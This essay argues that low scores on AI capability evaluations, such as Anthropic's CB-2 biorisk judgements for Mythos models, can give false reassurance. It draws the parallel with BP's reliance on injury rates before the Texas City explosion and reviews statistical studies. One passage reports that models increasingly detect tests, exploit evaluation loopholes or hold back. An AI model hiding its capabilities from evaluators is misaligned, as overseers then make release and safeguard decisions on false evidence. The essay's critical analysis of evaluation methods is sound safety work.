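# When capability evaluations give false reassurance about an AI system's danger

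## What capability evaluations are used to show

A capability evaluation is a test of what an AI system can do. Developers run these tests before they release a new system, and outside organisations run more. Many cover ordinary skills such as programming, but some cover skills that could contribute to a catastrophe, such as breaking into computer networks, helping to make a biological weapon, or doing AI research with no human involved. Developers treat a high score on a dangerous skill as a warning, and a low score as a reason to think the system is safe enough to release. Success on a test demonstrates the skill, but a system that fails may still be able to do the task under other conditions.

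### Four kinds of test

A multiple-choice benchmark is a fixed set of questions with an answer key, and a program computes the score. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, reports that leading models already outscore experts with doctorates on some benchmarks of biological and chemical skills relevant to misuse.

In an agent task, the system gets tools and a goal and works through many steps on its own. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests models before release, gave several such tasks to Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.1. One called for open-ended research and a written report. Another was a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible.

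In expert red-teaming, specialists such as virologists try to get dangerous help from the system and then judge how good the help was. An uplift trial gives the same task to people who have the system and people who do not. The difference in performance between the two groups is the uplift. A high benchmark score does not guarantee a large uplift.

Developers mix these methods. For biology, Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the technical report that accompanies the model, lists expert red-teaming, uplift trials and automated tests. The automated tests are quick to repeat, but the tasks in them are far removed from making an actual weapon. Work with human experts comes closer, but it is slow, expensive and partly a matter of opinion. Outside evaluators also rely on the developer for much of their evidence. For Mythos 5.1, METR relied mainly on material from Anthropic,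 including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview, and ran a few tests of its own over ten business days.

### How a score becomes a release decision

Most leading developers have written a safety framework, a document that ties test results to precautions. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. The basic form is an if-then rule. The developer picks a type of harm and sets a capability threshold, a level of ability that would make the harm much easier to cause. The developer then tests the model before release. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer must add heavier safeguards or hold the model back. Otherwise, the developer may release it with lighter safeguards.

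The frameworks differ in how much they leave to judgement. The start-up Magic sets numerical thresholds on capability benchmarks, and xAI bases its thresholds on public benchmark scores. OpenAI describes its levels in words, so people have to judge whether a model's scores meet them. A model reaches "High" if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm and "Critical" if it could open unprecedented new ones. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI commits to halting further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. All these thresholds concern what a model can do. AI frameworks typically lack the explicit numerical limits on risk that aviation and nuclear power set.

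A developer can also apply stronger safeguards when it is unsure whether a model has a dangerous ability. According to Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company released Claude Opus 4 under the safeguards of its third safety level because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level's threshold. Under such a rule, a developer can use lighter safeguards only if it can argue from the tests that the ability is absent.

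Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic defined CB-1 as the ability to meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon, and CB-2 as the ability to substitute for rare expert talent, which it regards as the limiting factor in developing new weapons. *Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels*, a June 2026 essay, points out that Anthropic introduced protective measures against both known and new weapons for the Mythos 5 generation while judging that only CB-1 had been met. The essay proposes warning levels between the two thresholds, since developers are already making decisions about models that fall between them.

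### The Mythos 5.2 judgement

On 9 November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 and judged that the model behind them had not crossed CB-2. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), reproduced several biology results from Anthropic's system card.

The results come from an exercise in which participants used Mythos 5.2 on one of two scientific scenarios, and graders then scored their reports. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other rare-earth elements. Neither is a weapon, so the scenarios appear to be stand-ins for weapons work, and the results are informative about that work only to the extent that the scenarios resemble it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment". The model cited papers of only shallow relevance and overrated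 the novelty of small variations on existing work. Anthropic concluded that the model is highly capable at literature review and computational analysis, but a poor judge of what is new or which technical details matter.

Other results from the same exercise are less reassuring. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5, released seven weeks earlier. Thirteen of the 16 participants in the bacteriophage scenario, and 14 of 16 in the other, said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. These estimates and self-reports are weak evidence. Still, one measure of usefulness nearly doubled while feasibility stayed low, and the conclusion depends on giving more weight to feasibility and the failures of judgement.

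The earlier judgements of 2026 were similar. In June, Anthropic placed Mythos 5 below CB-2 but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models", and added that without safeguards Mythos 5 could significantly help well-resourced attackers. On 1 September it placed Mythos 5.1 below the line "with some uncertainty". Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 justified its judgement on the grounds that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and had not improved on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying. This reasoning is sensible for any single release, but it can go wrong over many releases, because modest differences may add up to a large one and because the argument no longer holds once the weaknesses are gone.

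Mowshowitz objected to the document's conclusion on automated AI research, but agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 and thought it unlikely that such a small improvement had tipped the balance. Mowshowitz still expects a step change with some model at some point, when someone finds a way round the failures that currently hold these models back, and wrote of Anthropic's approach, "I am not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance." Mowshowitz also wanted to know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a similar worry among the limitations of its argument about misaligned models. It says that relevant capabilities and propensities might change suddenly with scale.

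An outside review of the previous model's biology results, *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, similarly concluded that the model was probably below the threshold but that the evidence would be too thin for stronger models. The reviewers noted that the expert evaluations may have involved fewer than ten people, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons, and suspected that one automated test gave the model too little compute to show its full ability. They were most troubled that Anthropic had disclosed no independent check of the chemical and biological findings, although it had brought in outsiders on other risks such as autonomy. These concerns don't make the CB-2 judgement wrong, and both sets of critics accept it, but their agreement applies only to one model at one time.

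### Capability is one part of risk

Several terms in this debate are easy to confuse. A hazard is a source of possible harm, such as a stock of a dangerous virus or a tank of flammable liquid. A capability is something a system can do, and propensity is how likely the system is to do it when it can. A safeguard is any technical or organisational measure meant to prevent a harm or limit the damage. Risk combines the likelihood and severity of a harm, so it depends on all of these, as well as on who is using the system and for what.

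Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 illustrate the distinction between capability and risk. They are the same underlying model, as Anthropic explains in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. The risk per user presumably differs, even though the underlying capability is the same. Their scores can also differ. On one test of scientific agent work, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* product page lists 75.3% for Mythos and 74.6% for Fable, and attributes gaps of this kind to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervene. Anyone who read the lower score as a measure of ability would slightly underestimate what the model can do.

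A model's propensities can also vary independently of its capabilities. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without its production safeguards, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A test of biological knowledge would not reveal this tendency.

### The reassuring inference

With those terms in place, the argument from a low score to a release can be written out in four claims.

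1. The system's score on the test is low.
2. So the system cannot do the task that the test represents.
3. So the failure pathway, the sequence of events by which the hazard would lead to the harm, is closed.
4. So the risk is acceptable.

A low score is useful only if the scoring is sound and "low" was defined before the results came in. A benchmark with a stated cut-off easily meets the second condition. A feasibility rating of 3 out of 10 is harder to place, because it is unclear whether a 5 would have changed the judgement. Mowshowitz makes this complaint about the missing number, and it seems fair, though a verbal threshold like CB-2 may not convert neatly into a single number.

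A low score shows that a system cannot do a task only if the test drew out the system's best performance, the questions fairly sampled the real task, and the system was not holding back. Bengio, Clare and colleagues report that models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected. Failed attempts, however many, do not rule out an ability that a single success would prove. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues observe that the worst behaviour found in testing is only a lower bound on the worst the system could do.

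The claim that a pathway is closed requires still more evidence. The missing ability must be essential to the pathway, and attackers must have no other way to get it. Mythos 5.2 is a poor judge of novelty, but a team with one good scientist may already have that judgement and want the model only for the literature and the computing, where it is strong. A later technique might also repair the weakness after release. Anthropic stated that Mythos 5 was below CB-2 but that, without safeguards, it could still significantly help a well-resourced attacker. The low result therefore did not mean that the pathway was closed, and any protection had to come from the safeguards.

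The last step, concluding that the risk is acceptable, requires that the other pathways to serious harm are covered, that the safeguards work in practice, and that someone has decided how much risk to accept. The frameworks concentrate on a subset of harms and rarely quantify tolerable risk, so a developer can satisfy every test in a framework without ever arguing for this step.

Small doubts about each inference also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three inferences has a 90% chance of holding if the ones before it hold. The probability that all three hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The remaining 27% is the chance that the argument fails to justify reassurance, not the chance of a catastrophe, because the system may be harmless even if the argument fails.

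### Two ways to be wrong

An indicator is a measured quantity that people use to judge something they cannot measure directly. A capability score is an indicator when people use it to judge an AI system's danger, and it can make the system seem more or less dangerous than it is.

| | Danger is in fact low | Danger is in fact high or growing |
|---|---|---|
| **Indicator suggests acceptable danger** | Correct reassurance | False reassurance |
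| **Indicator suggests high danger** | False alarm | Correct warning |

False alarms do harm, because heavy safeguards hinder legitimate biologists and delayed releases withhold the model's benefits. But people notice false alarms, since those affected complain and the developer has a reason to look again. False reassurance can go uncorrected for years. Catastrophes are rare, so a developer whose indicator has stopped tracking the danger will usually see none, just like a developer whose indicator works. A stricter threshold reduces false reassurance but causes more false alarms, and only a better test can reduce both.

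Companies in the process industries, such as chemicals and oil refining, relied on this sort of indicator when they took falling injury rates as proof that major accidents were under control. BP did so before the 2005 explosion at its Texas City refinery. This history is useful here because the accidents happened, so investigators could compare the injury rates with the causes. Nobody has yet been able to make that check for an AI-enabled biological catastrophe.

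## Accident investigations and the record of low injury rates

An explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City, Texas, on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured 180 others. Shortly before the explosion, contract workers had returned to their trailers from a lunch celebrating the site's excellent injury record, according to *Oil Firms, Regulators Miss Major Accident Indicators* (Insurance Journal, 2012). The injury rate really was low, and BP's managers took this as evidence that the refinery as a whole was getting safer.

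Two investigations examined that belief. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents, traced the causes of the explosion in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). At the board's urging, BP commissioned the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually called the Baker Panel after its chair, former US Secretary of State James Baker. The panel examined how BP managed safety at all five of its US refineries, but its charter excluded the causes of the explosion.

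Both investigations distinguish personal safety from process safety. Personal safety means protecting individual workers from injuries such as falls, cuts and vehicle accidents. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and toxic releases from an industrial process.

### The overfilled tower

On the morning of the explosion, workers restarted a 52-metre-tall distillation tower after a maintenance outage. The procedure required liquid to flow out through a valve as fresh liquid came in, but an operator had closed the valve, and the crew pumped in flammable hydrocarbons for more than three hours with nothing going out. The level instrument malfunctioned and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. At 1:04 p.m. the liquid was about 48 metres high, but the control system showed 2.4 metres.

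The liquid spilled into a pipe that ran down from the top of the tower. As the pipe filled, the pressure at its lower end roughly tripled, and three relief valves opened for six minutes. They discharged into a drum with a vent stack open to the air. A safer design would have sent the discharge to a flare, which burns off vapour. The drum overfilled, liquid shot out of the stack, and the vapour formed a cloud near the ground. An idling pickup truck about 25 feet from the drum probably ignited it. All 15 people killed were contractors working in or around trailers, some of which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the drum.

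Nothing in this sequence resembles a fall or a cut, so a site could eliminate both and still have the same accident. The early steps had also happened many times without hurting anyone. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board reviewed the control system's records and found that, in over three quarters of the tower's start-ups in the previous five years, the level had risen above the range of its instrument. In nearly half, it stayed there for more than an hour. Operators didn't report these episodes, and managers didn't look for them in the computer history.

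The vent stack had released flammable material in eight earlier incidents. BP's databases had no record of three of them, and BP investigated only two of the eight as safety incidents. An injury count would include such a release only if someone happened to be close enough to be hurt.

### Two sets of numbers

The usual American measure of personal safety is the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries that meet the official reporting definition per 200,000 hours worked. One hundred full-time employees work roughly that many hours in a year.

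A major accident can add little to this figure. Suppose a site's staff work 4 million hours a year and suffer 20 recordable injuries, which gives a rate of 1.0. An explosion that killed 15 workers would add 0.75 to that year's rate and nothing to the rates for the earlier years in which the site was deteriorating. This calculation uses BP's method, which counted a death the same as any other recordable injury. The official rate leaves out deaths. A large leak that hurt nobody would add nothing under either method.

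The table shows the refinery's injury and process safety records over the same years. A loss-of-containment incident is an escape of material from the pipes and vessels meant to hold it. Action items are the repairs and other corrections that audits and investigations call for.

| Period | Personal safety | Process safety |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | BP study rates performance "excellent" | 399 loss-of-containment incidents; 95% closure rate for process safety action items |
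| 2003 | BP audit finds personal safety strong | 493 loss-of-containment incidents |
| 2004 | "Best ever" recordable injury rate, reported in July | 607 loss-of-containment incidents; 79% closure rate for process safety action items, against a target of 90%; only 33% of action items from process incident investigations closed by year end |
| Before the explosion in 2005 | Recordable rate about one third of the industry average | Tower level above the instrument's range in over three quarters of start-ups in five years |

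The process figures also have problems. Some of the rise from 399 to 607 could reflect better reporting, because BP told a board committee in 2003 that it would start monitoring losses of containment, and people tend to report more of whatever their employer has begun to count. BP's 2002 study counted only about 80 hydrocarbon releases across 2000 and 2001, so the definitions probably differed too.

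Not every process measure got steadily worse. According to the Baker Panel, overdue equipment inspections at Texas City fell from 8,050 in 2000 to 1,641 in 2003, then rose slightly to 1,788 in 2004. A manager who used this as the only measure of process safety would have seen several years of progress. The trend would have been misleading, because more than 1,600 inspections were still overdue.

Financial losses are harder to explain by a change in reporting habits. In August 2004 the Texas City refinery's process safety manager showed colleagues that the refinery accounted for $136 million of process safety losses so far that year, over 90% of the total for all BP's refineries. One fire in March, from a ruptured furnace pipe, caused $30 million in damage. The year before, an inspector had recommended examining the piping, but nobody did.

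### Warnings inside BP

People at BP had warned of a major accident for years. The 2002 study described "serious concerns about the potential for a major site incident" and linked them to the number of hydrocarbon releases. A follow-up attributed the refinery's poor condition to a decade of cuts in maintenance spending. In March 2004 BP's internal auditors reviewed audits of 35 business units and found that units often did not understand or address their major hazards.

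The response to the 2004 audit focused mostly on personal safety. The head of BP's refining and marketing business told managers to concentrate on vehicle safety and on rules for tasks such as lifting and working at heights. He visited Texas City that July, four months after the furnace fire and two months after a contractor had died in a fall. The site reported its "best ever" injury rate and a plan to improve compliance with the rules, but it had no plan to address the decline in process safety. In September, hot water and steam burned three workers, two of them fatally.

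In an August presentation, the process safety manager attributed the neglect to the infrequency of major process accidents, which makes them easy to ignore despite the enormous damage they do. By November the refinery's leaders were showing supervisors a slide headed "Texas City is not a safe place to work", along with photographs of the 23 workers killed there since 1974. But the action items in that presentation still emphasised following work rules.

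In late 2004 the refinery's manager commissioned a survey from the Telos Group, a consultancy on safety culture. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people. In January 2005 it reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents". Workers thought their managers were "too worried about seat belts" and not worried enough about a disaster. The consultants wrote that managers might behave this way because individual injuries counted against the manager on duty, while the consequences of neglected equipment might appear under a different manager. The injury rate was also the only safety measure in the site's bonus scheme for 2003–2004.

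The refinery's safety business plan, dated 15 March 2005, warned that the site would likely "kill someone in the next 12-18 months". On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the manager told supervisors that safety performance so far that year "may be the best ever".

Refinery managers had presented the main Telos findings to senior executives in February, along with the previous year's three deaths and the poor closure rate for action items. BP's vice president for health, safety and environment in refining later told investigators that the executives had considered intervening further at Texas City but had not done so because injury rates had improved.

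This testimony is the most direct evidence in the case that the indicator changed a decision, but it is one person's account, given after a disaster, of what a group had been thinking. Pressure to cut spending could also explain the decision. BP's refining leadership had asked for a 25% budget cut for 2005, and the refinery's manager had won back less than half of it. The vice president's explanation gains some credibility from being unflattering to BP, and it fits the praise that executives were giving the site that spring. Both explanations may be true, since a good injury rate makes a budget cut easier to defend.

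The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace safety regulator, also relied on injury rates. It concentrated on sites with high rates, so a refinery with a low rate got less attention. Between 1995 and March 2005, federal inspectors made no planned comprehensive process safety inspections of oil refineries. OSHA had known about the problem with relying on injury rates since 1989, when an explosion at a petrochemical plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people. In its report on that accident, it noted that the petrochemical industry had fewer accidents than the rest of manufacturing by the usual measures, and proposed considering the risk of catastrophe when setting priorities.

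### The Baker Panel's finding

The Baker Panel concluded that BP had wrongly taken its improving injury rates as a sign that process safety at its US refineries was good enough. Reliance on these rates, together with a poor understanding of process safety, had created "a false sense of confidence". A low capability score can give the same kind of false reassurance, although an injury rate counts harm that has already happened and a capability score records what a system managed to do in a test.

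BP tracked losses of containment and overdue inspections, but the panel found that it "did not understand or accept" what they indicated about the risk of a major accident. Part of the trouble was that staff combined figures from different refineries at each stage of reporting up the company, so the average could hide a bad trend at one site. In 2003 BP's safety staff told the board committee that they would monitor both measures, but their annual report the following year contained neither.

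BP had also received a specific warning about injury rates. Three incidents at its Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000, including a large fire, led to an investigation by the UK's Health and Safety Executive. The investigators criticised BP for "incorrect assumptions about performance based on lost time accident frequencies". BP agreed that such figures could "provide a false sense of security". In 2004 three BP engineers published an article on the lessons of Grangemouth, recommending separate performance indicators for major hazards. One of them was the process safety manager at Texas City, the refinery that later exploded, but BP's leaders continued to rely on injury rates.

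The panel's work at the other refineries shows that process measures can also mislead. BP's figures for its Cherry Point refinery listed almost no overdue inspections, but the panel's consultants found several for vessels and many for pipes. Some refineries counted each overdue measuring point on a pipe, while others counted whole piping systems, so their totals could not be compared. The Whiting refinery supplied three inconsistent sets of figures. The panel also noted that a refinery can inspect nearly everything on time and still have a catastrophic accident.

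The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade body, published a standard on process safety indicators in April 2010, following a recommendation from the Texas City investigation. In *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion*, from March 2025, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board counted this standard among the industry's improvements. By then, the agency had closed 25 of its 26 recommendations. In the one still open, it asks OSHA to require a safety review before organisational changes such as mergers, staff cuts and budget cuts.

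### Longford and Deepwater Horizon

Before Texas City, a major accident had already happened at another company with a good injury record. On 25 September 1998 an explosion at Esso's gas plant at Longford, in the Australian state of Victoria, killed two workers, injured eight, and cut off most of the state's gas supply for about two weeks. In *Lessons from Longford* (2000), the sociologist Andrew Hopkins described Esso's record on lost-time injuries, those that keep a worker off the job, as enviable, but argued that the company had focused on them at the expense of major hazards. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board drew on Hopkins's work in its Texas City investigation. The Longford case is valuable partly because it involved a different company in a different country.

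BP was involved again on 20 April 2010, when a blowout (an uncontrolled release of oil and gas) at its Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 people, injured 17 and destroyed the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon. The drilling contractor Transocean operated the rig. On the day of the accident, officials from both companies were praising the crew for a low rate of personal injuries, according to Insurance Journal.

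The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in its preliminary findings, *At the Time of 2010 Gulf Blowout, Transocean, BP, Industry Associations* (July 2012), that BP and Transocean had focused on injury rates and similar personal safety issues instead of the hazards of the drilling process. Its investigator Cheryl MacKenzie saw an "eerie resemblance" to Texas City. *BP 'slipped and tripped' to Macondo disaster* (Process Engineering, 2012) reported that trade associations and US regulators also judged offshore safety largely by injury and death figures. The Board's *Drilling Rig Explosion and Fire at the Macondo Well* (2016), a later volume of the full investigation, lists safety performance indicators among its key issues.

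Better measures were available for drilling. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board described some in a presentation on the accident, and its examples included the number of "kicks", unplanned flows of oil, gas or water into a well, and how well crews responded to them. A kick that a crew fails to control can become a blowout, so these measures reflect the risk of a blowout, unlike counts of dropped tools and twisted ankles. In December 2009 oil and gas flowed up a well onto another Transocean rig, in the North Sea, and the crew narrowly avoided a disaster, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *BP, Transocean faulted over preventive efforts in gulf spill* (2012). An injury rate would not capture such a near miss.

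Transocean responded to the preliminary findings by saying it was "gratified" that the agency had recognised its commitment to personal safety. That was a fair reading of one finding, but it did not answer the main criticism. Still, the praise for the crew is weaker evidence than the testimony from Texas City, because it shows that managers valued the injury rate on the day of the blowout, but not that the rate led anyone to skip a check on the well.

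### Cases chosen by their outcome

Investigators can reconstruct a single accident in great detail. At Texas City they reviewed over 30,000 documents, held 370 interviews, tested the instruments and recovered years of data from the control system. This one counterexample is enough to refute the claim that a low injury rate guarantees process safety. The investigation also shows why the claim is false, since the physical events that led to the explosion included ones that injury statistics leave out.

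The weaker claim that plants with low injury rates have fewer disasters than other plants is still plausible, because a company that is careful about ladders may also be careful about valves. In Safety+Health's *A 'significant and disturbing trend'*, Charles Drevna, president of a refiners' trade association, defended a version of this claim, saying that refineries protect their workers better than almost any other manufacturing industry. In the same article, Bill Hoyle, a former manager of investigations at the U.S. Chemical Safety Board, disputed the idea that low injury rates indicate a safe workplace. He pointed out that Texas City had had a very low injury rate while its process safety programme was "in shambles". His example shows that a plant can have a low injury rate and poor process safety, but not how often this happens.

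Investigators study plants where something went wrong, so their reports alone can't show whether plants with low injury rates have fewer disasters. Suppose 500 plants have low injury rates and 500 have high ones. Over ten years, six of the high-rate plants and two of the low-rate plants have a disaster. The investigations at those two low-rate plants would read much like the one at Texas City, describing a good safety record and a wrecked process unit. Yet a low-rate plant would have had only a third of the risk of a high-rate one (2 in 500 against 6 in 500). If the disasters had instead split four and four, the injury rate would not have helped predict them, but the investigations at the low-rate plants could read the same.

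Hindsight makes the warnings look clearer than they were. An investigator who knows which tower overflowed can pick out the relevant documents from 30,000, while a manager in 2004 had to read them alongside every other complaint and forecast. The business plan's prediction of a death, for example, did not require anyone to foresee an explosion. Texas City had lost 23 workers in 30 years, three of them in 2004, which was reason enough to expect another death within 18 months. Hindsight affects the records of tower levels and action items less, because the refinery produced them before anyone knew the outcome, but investigators still chose which of them to emphasise.

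The Baker Panel reviewed Texas City and four refineries that had not exploded, which allows a partial comparison. It found serious process safety weaknesses at all five, including tolerance of serious departures from safe practice. The Toledo refinery reported 99 losses of containment in 2005, more than five times as many as Carson, the next highest of the four. So the warning signs at Texas City also existed at refineries that had no comparable disaster at the time. How much this counts against the signs as predictors depends on the period considered, because Toledo had a fatal fire in 2022. Five refineries under one owner are too few to estimate how well an injury rate predicts major accidents. That requires records from many plants, including those that had no major accident.

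## Statistical tests of whether injury rates predict major accidents

Several research teams have compared injury rates with deaths or major accidents across many workplaces to test an old belief that a company which prevents small accidents will also prevent large ones. In the 1930s Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurer, analysed about 50,000 incidents and reported that for every major injury there were 29 minor injuries and 300 accidents that hurt nobody. Safety managers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

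### The Heinrich triangle

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) describes two ideas that grew out of this work. The first is that minor accidents outnumber severe ones by a consistent ratio. The second is that minor and severe accidents have similar causes. Only the second would justify treating a falling injury rate as evidence that disasters are becoming less likely.

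The shape of the triangle doesn't establish that preventing minor injuries also prevents major accidents. A plant might have 29 cut hands for every explosion, and better gloves would change that ratio by preventing cuts without making an explosion less likely. Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio, because the original data are no longer available. The safety writer Fred Manuele has also argued that deaths and severe injuries often occur without warning from lesser incidents.

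L. J. Bellamy's analysis of 23,000 serious reportable incidents, described in *Lagging or leading?* (Yorio, Haas and colleagues, 2020), gives better support to a narrower version of the idea. Bellamy concluded that frequent, mild incidents can reveal the causes of severe ones, but only within the same hazard category. For example, a near-fall from a scaffold provides information about fatal falls but almost none about vapour clouds.

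### Chemical plants

The closest statistical test of the Texas City question covers American chemical facilities. A 1996 Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule requires most facilities that store more than a set quantity of any of 140 toxic or flammable chemicals to report their accidents over the previous five years. OSHA collects injury records separately. Elliott, Kleindorfer and colleagues matched the two sets of records by name and address in *Linking OII and RMP\*Info Data* (2007). They could link 1,086 of the 15,219 facilities in the EPA's database to injury records for 1996–2000.

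The analysis covered two kinds of chemical accident. The first injured somebody, on or off the site. The second caused a death, at least $100,000 of property damage, environmental damage, an evacuation, or an order for people nearby to stay indoors. The table gives injury rates as recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers per year.

| Result of the accident | Facilities with such an accident | Their average injury rate | Average rate at the other facilities | p-value after allowing for hazard |
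|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injury | 95 | 3.36 | 3.42 | 0.14 |
| Death, major damage, evacuation or sheltering | 53 | 2.62 | 3.46 | 0.091 |

In the raw figures, facilities that had accidents had slightly better injury records than the rest. For the second kind of accident, their injury rate was 24% lower. Taken at face value, this would mean that a lower injury rate indicates a higher risk of an accident.

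The more likely explanation is that the facilities did very different work. Poultry processors have many injuries but hold few dangerous chemicals, while petrochemical plants have few injuries and large stocks. To allow for this, Elliott and colleagues gave each facility a hazard score. For each chemical, they divided the largest quantity on site by the reporting threshold and took the logarithm to base 2, and then they added up the results:

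total hazard = Σ log₂(maximum quantity ÷ threshold)

A facility with one chemical at four times its threshold quantity has a hazard score of 2, and each further doubling of the quantity adds 1. Facilities with high injury rates tended to have low hazard scores (a correlation of −0.44), so the raw comparison partly reflected differences between poultry plants and petrochemical plants.

Once they allowed for hazard, Elliott and colleagues found no statistically significant association between injury rates and either kind of accident. Researchers usually call an association significant when its p-value, the probability of seeing one at least as strong by chance if none exists, is below 0.05. An odds ratio compares the odds of an event in two situations, where the odds are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't. Elliott and colleagues let the odds ratio vary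 with the injury rate, so their result is a curve rather than a single number. For accidents with injuries, the curve rose at facilities with more than 10 injuries per 100 workers a year, though the rise could be due to chance. For the more serious category, they saw no consistent trend. When they looked separately at 335 food manufacturers and 228 chemical manufacturers, the pattern for accidents with injuries was similar and again far from significant.

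They concluded that there was "only weak evidence" that good everyday safety prevents major accidents. They found limited support for the claim that a high injury rate goes with a high risk of chemical accidents. They found no support for the claim that a low injury rate goes with a low risk, which is the version BP's managers relied on.

The study could easily have missed a moderate association, because only 53 facilities had an accident of the more serious kind and only about three of the 1,086 had one that killed anyone. The injury and accident records also cover the same five years, so the study doesn't test whether a good injury record in one year predicts a safe plant in the next. And a worker hurt in a chemical release could appear in both databases, which would tend to create a positive association even if everyday safety had no effect. The researchers still found little association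 for accidents with injuries, which is a point against the triangle.

### Deaths and near misses in mines

American mines offer far more data. Every mine must report its injuries to a federal regulator, along with certain dangerous events that hurt nobody, such as roof falls, fires and hoisting equipment failures. Yorio and Moore followed 27,446 mines from 2000 to 2012 and tested whether each type of event in one year predicted a death at the same mine in the next. Yorio and colleagues repeated the analysis with 24,910 mines from 2006 to 2017.

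The table gives the odds ratio for each additional event. A value of 1 means no association, and 1.10 means that each additional event was associated with 10% higher odds of a death the following year.

| Event in the previous year | 2000–2012, each type alone | 2000–2012, allowing for hours worked and the other types | 2006–2017, allowing for hours worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 | Not significant |
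| Injury with lost or restricted days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.02 |
| Other reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) | 1.04 |
| Reportable event with no injury | 1.08 | 1.02 | 1.03 |

Much of the apparent link in the first column comes from mine size. A large mine has more workers, so it has more injuries and more deaths, however well its managers run it. Most of the association disappears in the second column. The remaining association in the two right-hand columns is small for any one event, but it can add up. If each lost-time injury raises the odds of a death by 2%, a mine with 20 more such injuries than another mine of the same size has about 49% higher odds (1.02 to the power of 20).

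Disabling injuries predicted deaths only in the first study, and ordinary injuries only in the second, even though the study periods overlap by seven years. The models also don't control for the type of mine. Nearly half the mines in each study dug sand and gravel, and others were coal mines, which may have both more injuries and more deaths because the work is more dangerous. This difference in hazard could be creating the link between injuries and deaths in the mining studies, whereas Elliott and colleagues had to control for hazard because it was hiding a possible link. So the mining studies are good evidence that injuries and later deaths occur at the same mines, but weaker evidence that reducing injuries would prevent deaths.

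Reportable events without injury were the only type that predicted deaths in every version of the analysis. Yorio and Moore compared mines that had a death in the following year with mines that did not. Lost-time injuries were about twice as frequent at the mines with a death (3.62 against 1.70 per 200,000 hours), and reportable events without injury were nearly seven times as frequent (1.21 against 0.18). About three quarters of these no-injury events were falls of rock from the roof or working face. This result fits Bellamy's point about hazard categories, because a roof fall that misses everyone is the same physical event as one that kills someone. The type of mine could also explain part of this gap.

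Counts of near misses also depend on people's willingness to report them. Yorio and colleagues found that mines reported 67% more near misses in the year after a death. Some of the increase may reflect more dangerous conditions, but they took it as a sign that a death makes workers and managers more alert. If so, a mine could have a low count because it is safe or because nobody there has had reason to worry yet.

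Both mining studies also treated a single death and a disaster as the same outcome. They counted a year with any deaths at a mine as one event, however many people died, so the 2010 explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine, which killed 29 miners, counted the same as one miner crushed by a rock. This was sensible, because a single catastrophe would otherwise have dominated the results. But 392 of the 469 deaths in the later study were the only death at their mine that year, so the odds ratios mainly describe accidents that kill one person. A separate model of explosions might give quite different results.

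Offshore researchers have studied events more closely linked to disasters by counting leaks of oil and gas, which are fairly common and are an early step towards a fire or explosion. Yorio and colleagues summarise one such study, by Kongsvik, Johnsen and Sklet, of 28 offshore installations. It surveyed 2,188 workers about how seriously their workplace took safety, then recorded incidents for a year. The survey answers predicted these incidents, and incidents in the year before the survey also predicted the answers. This supports measuring something other than injuries, but the study didn't test whether a low injury rate goes with fewer leaks.

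### Airlines and other negative results

In some industries the association is negative. *Passenger-mortality Risk Estimates Provide Perspectives About Airline Safety* (Flight Safety Foundation, 2000), by Arnold Barnett and Alexander Wang, compared the major US airlines between January 1990 and March 1996. For each airline, Barnett and Wang calculated the chance that a passenger on a randomly chosen flight would be killed. They scored each crash by the fraction of passengers killed, so a crash that killed a fifth of them counted as 0.2, and divided the total by the number of flights.

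Barnett and Wang then compared this risk with each airline's rate of non-fatal events. The correlation was −0.10 for incidents, −0.29 for accidents and −0.34 for serious accidents alone, so airlines with more non-fatal events had a slightly lower death risk. Similarly, from the early 1970s to the mid-1980s, the rate of reported incidents and accidents at major US airlines doubled, while the death risk to passengers fell to a third of its earlier level. They concluded that non-fatal events are useful for learning how to prevent accidents but not for measuring how safe an airline currently is.

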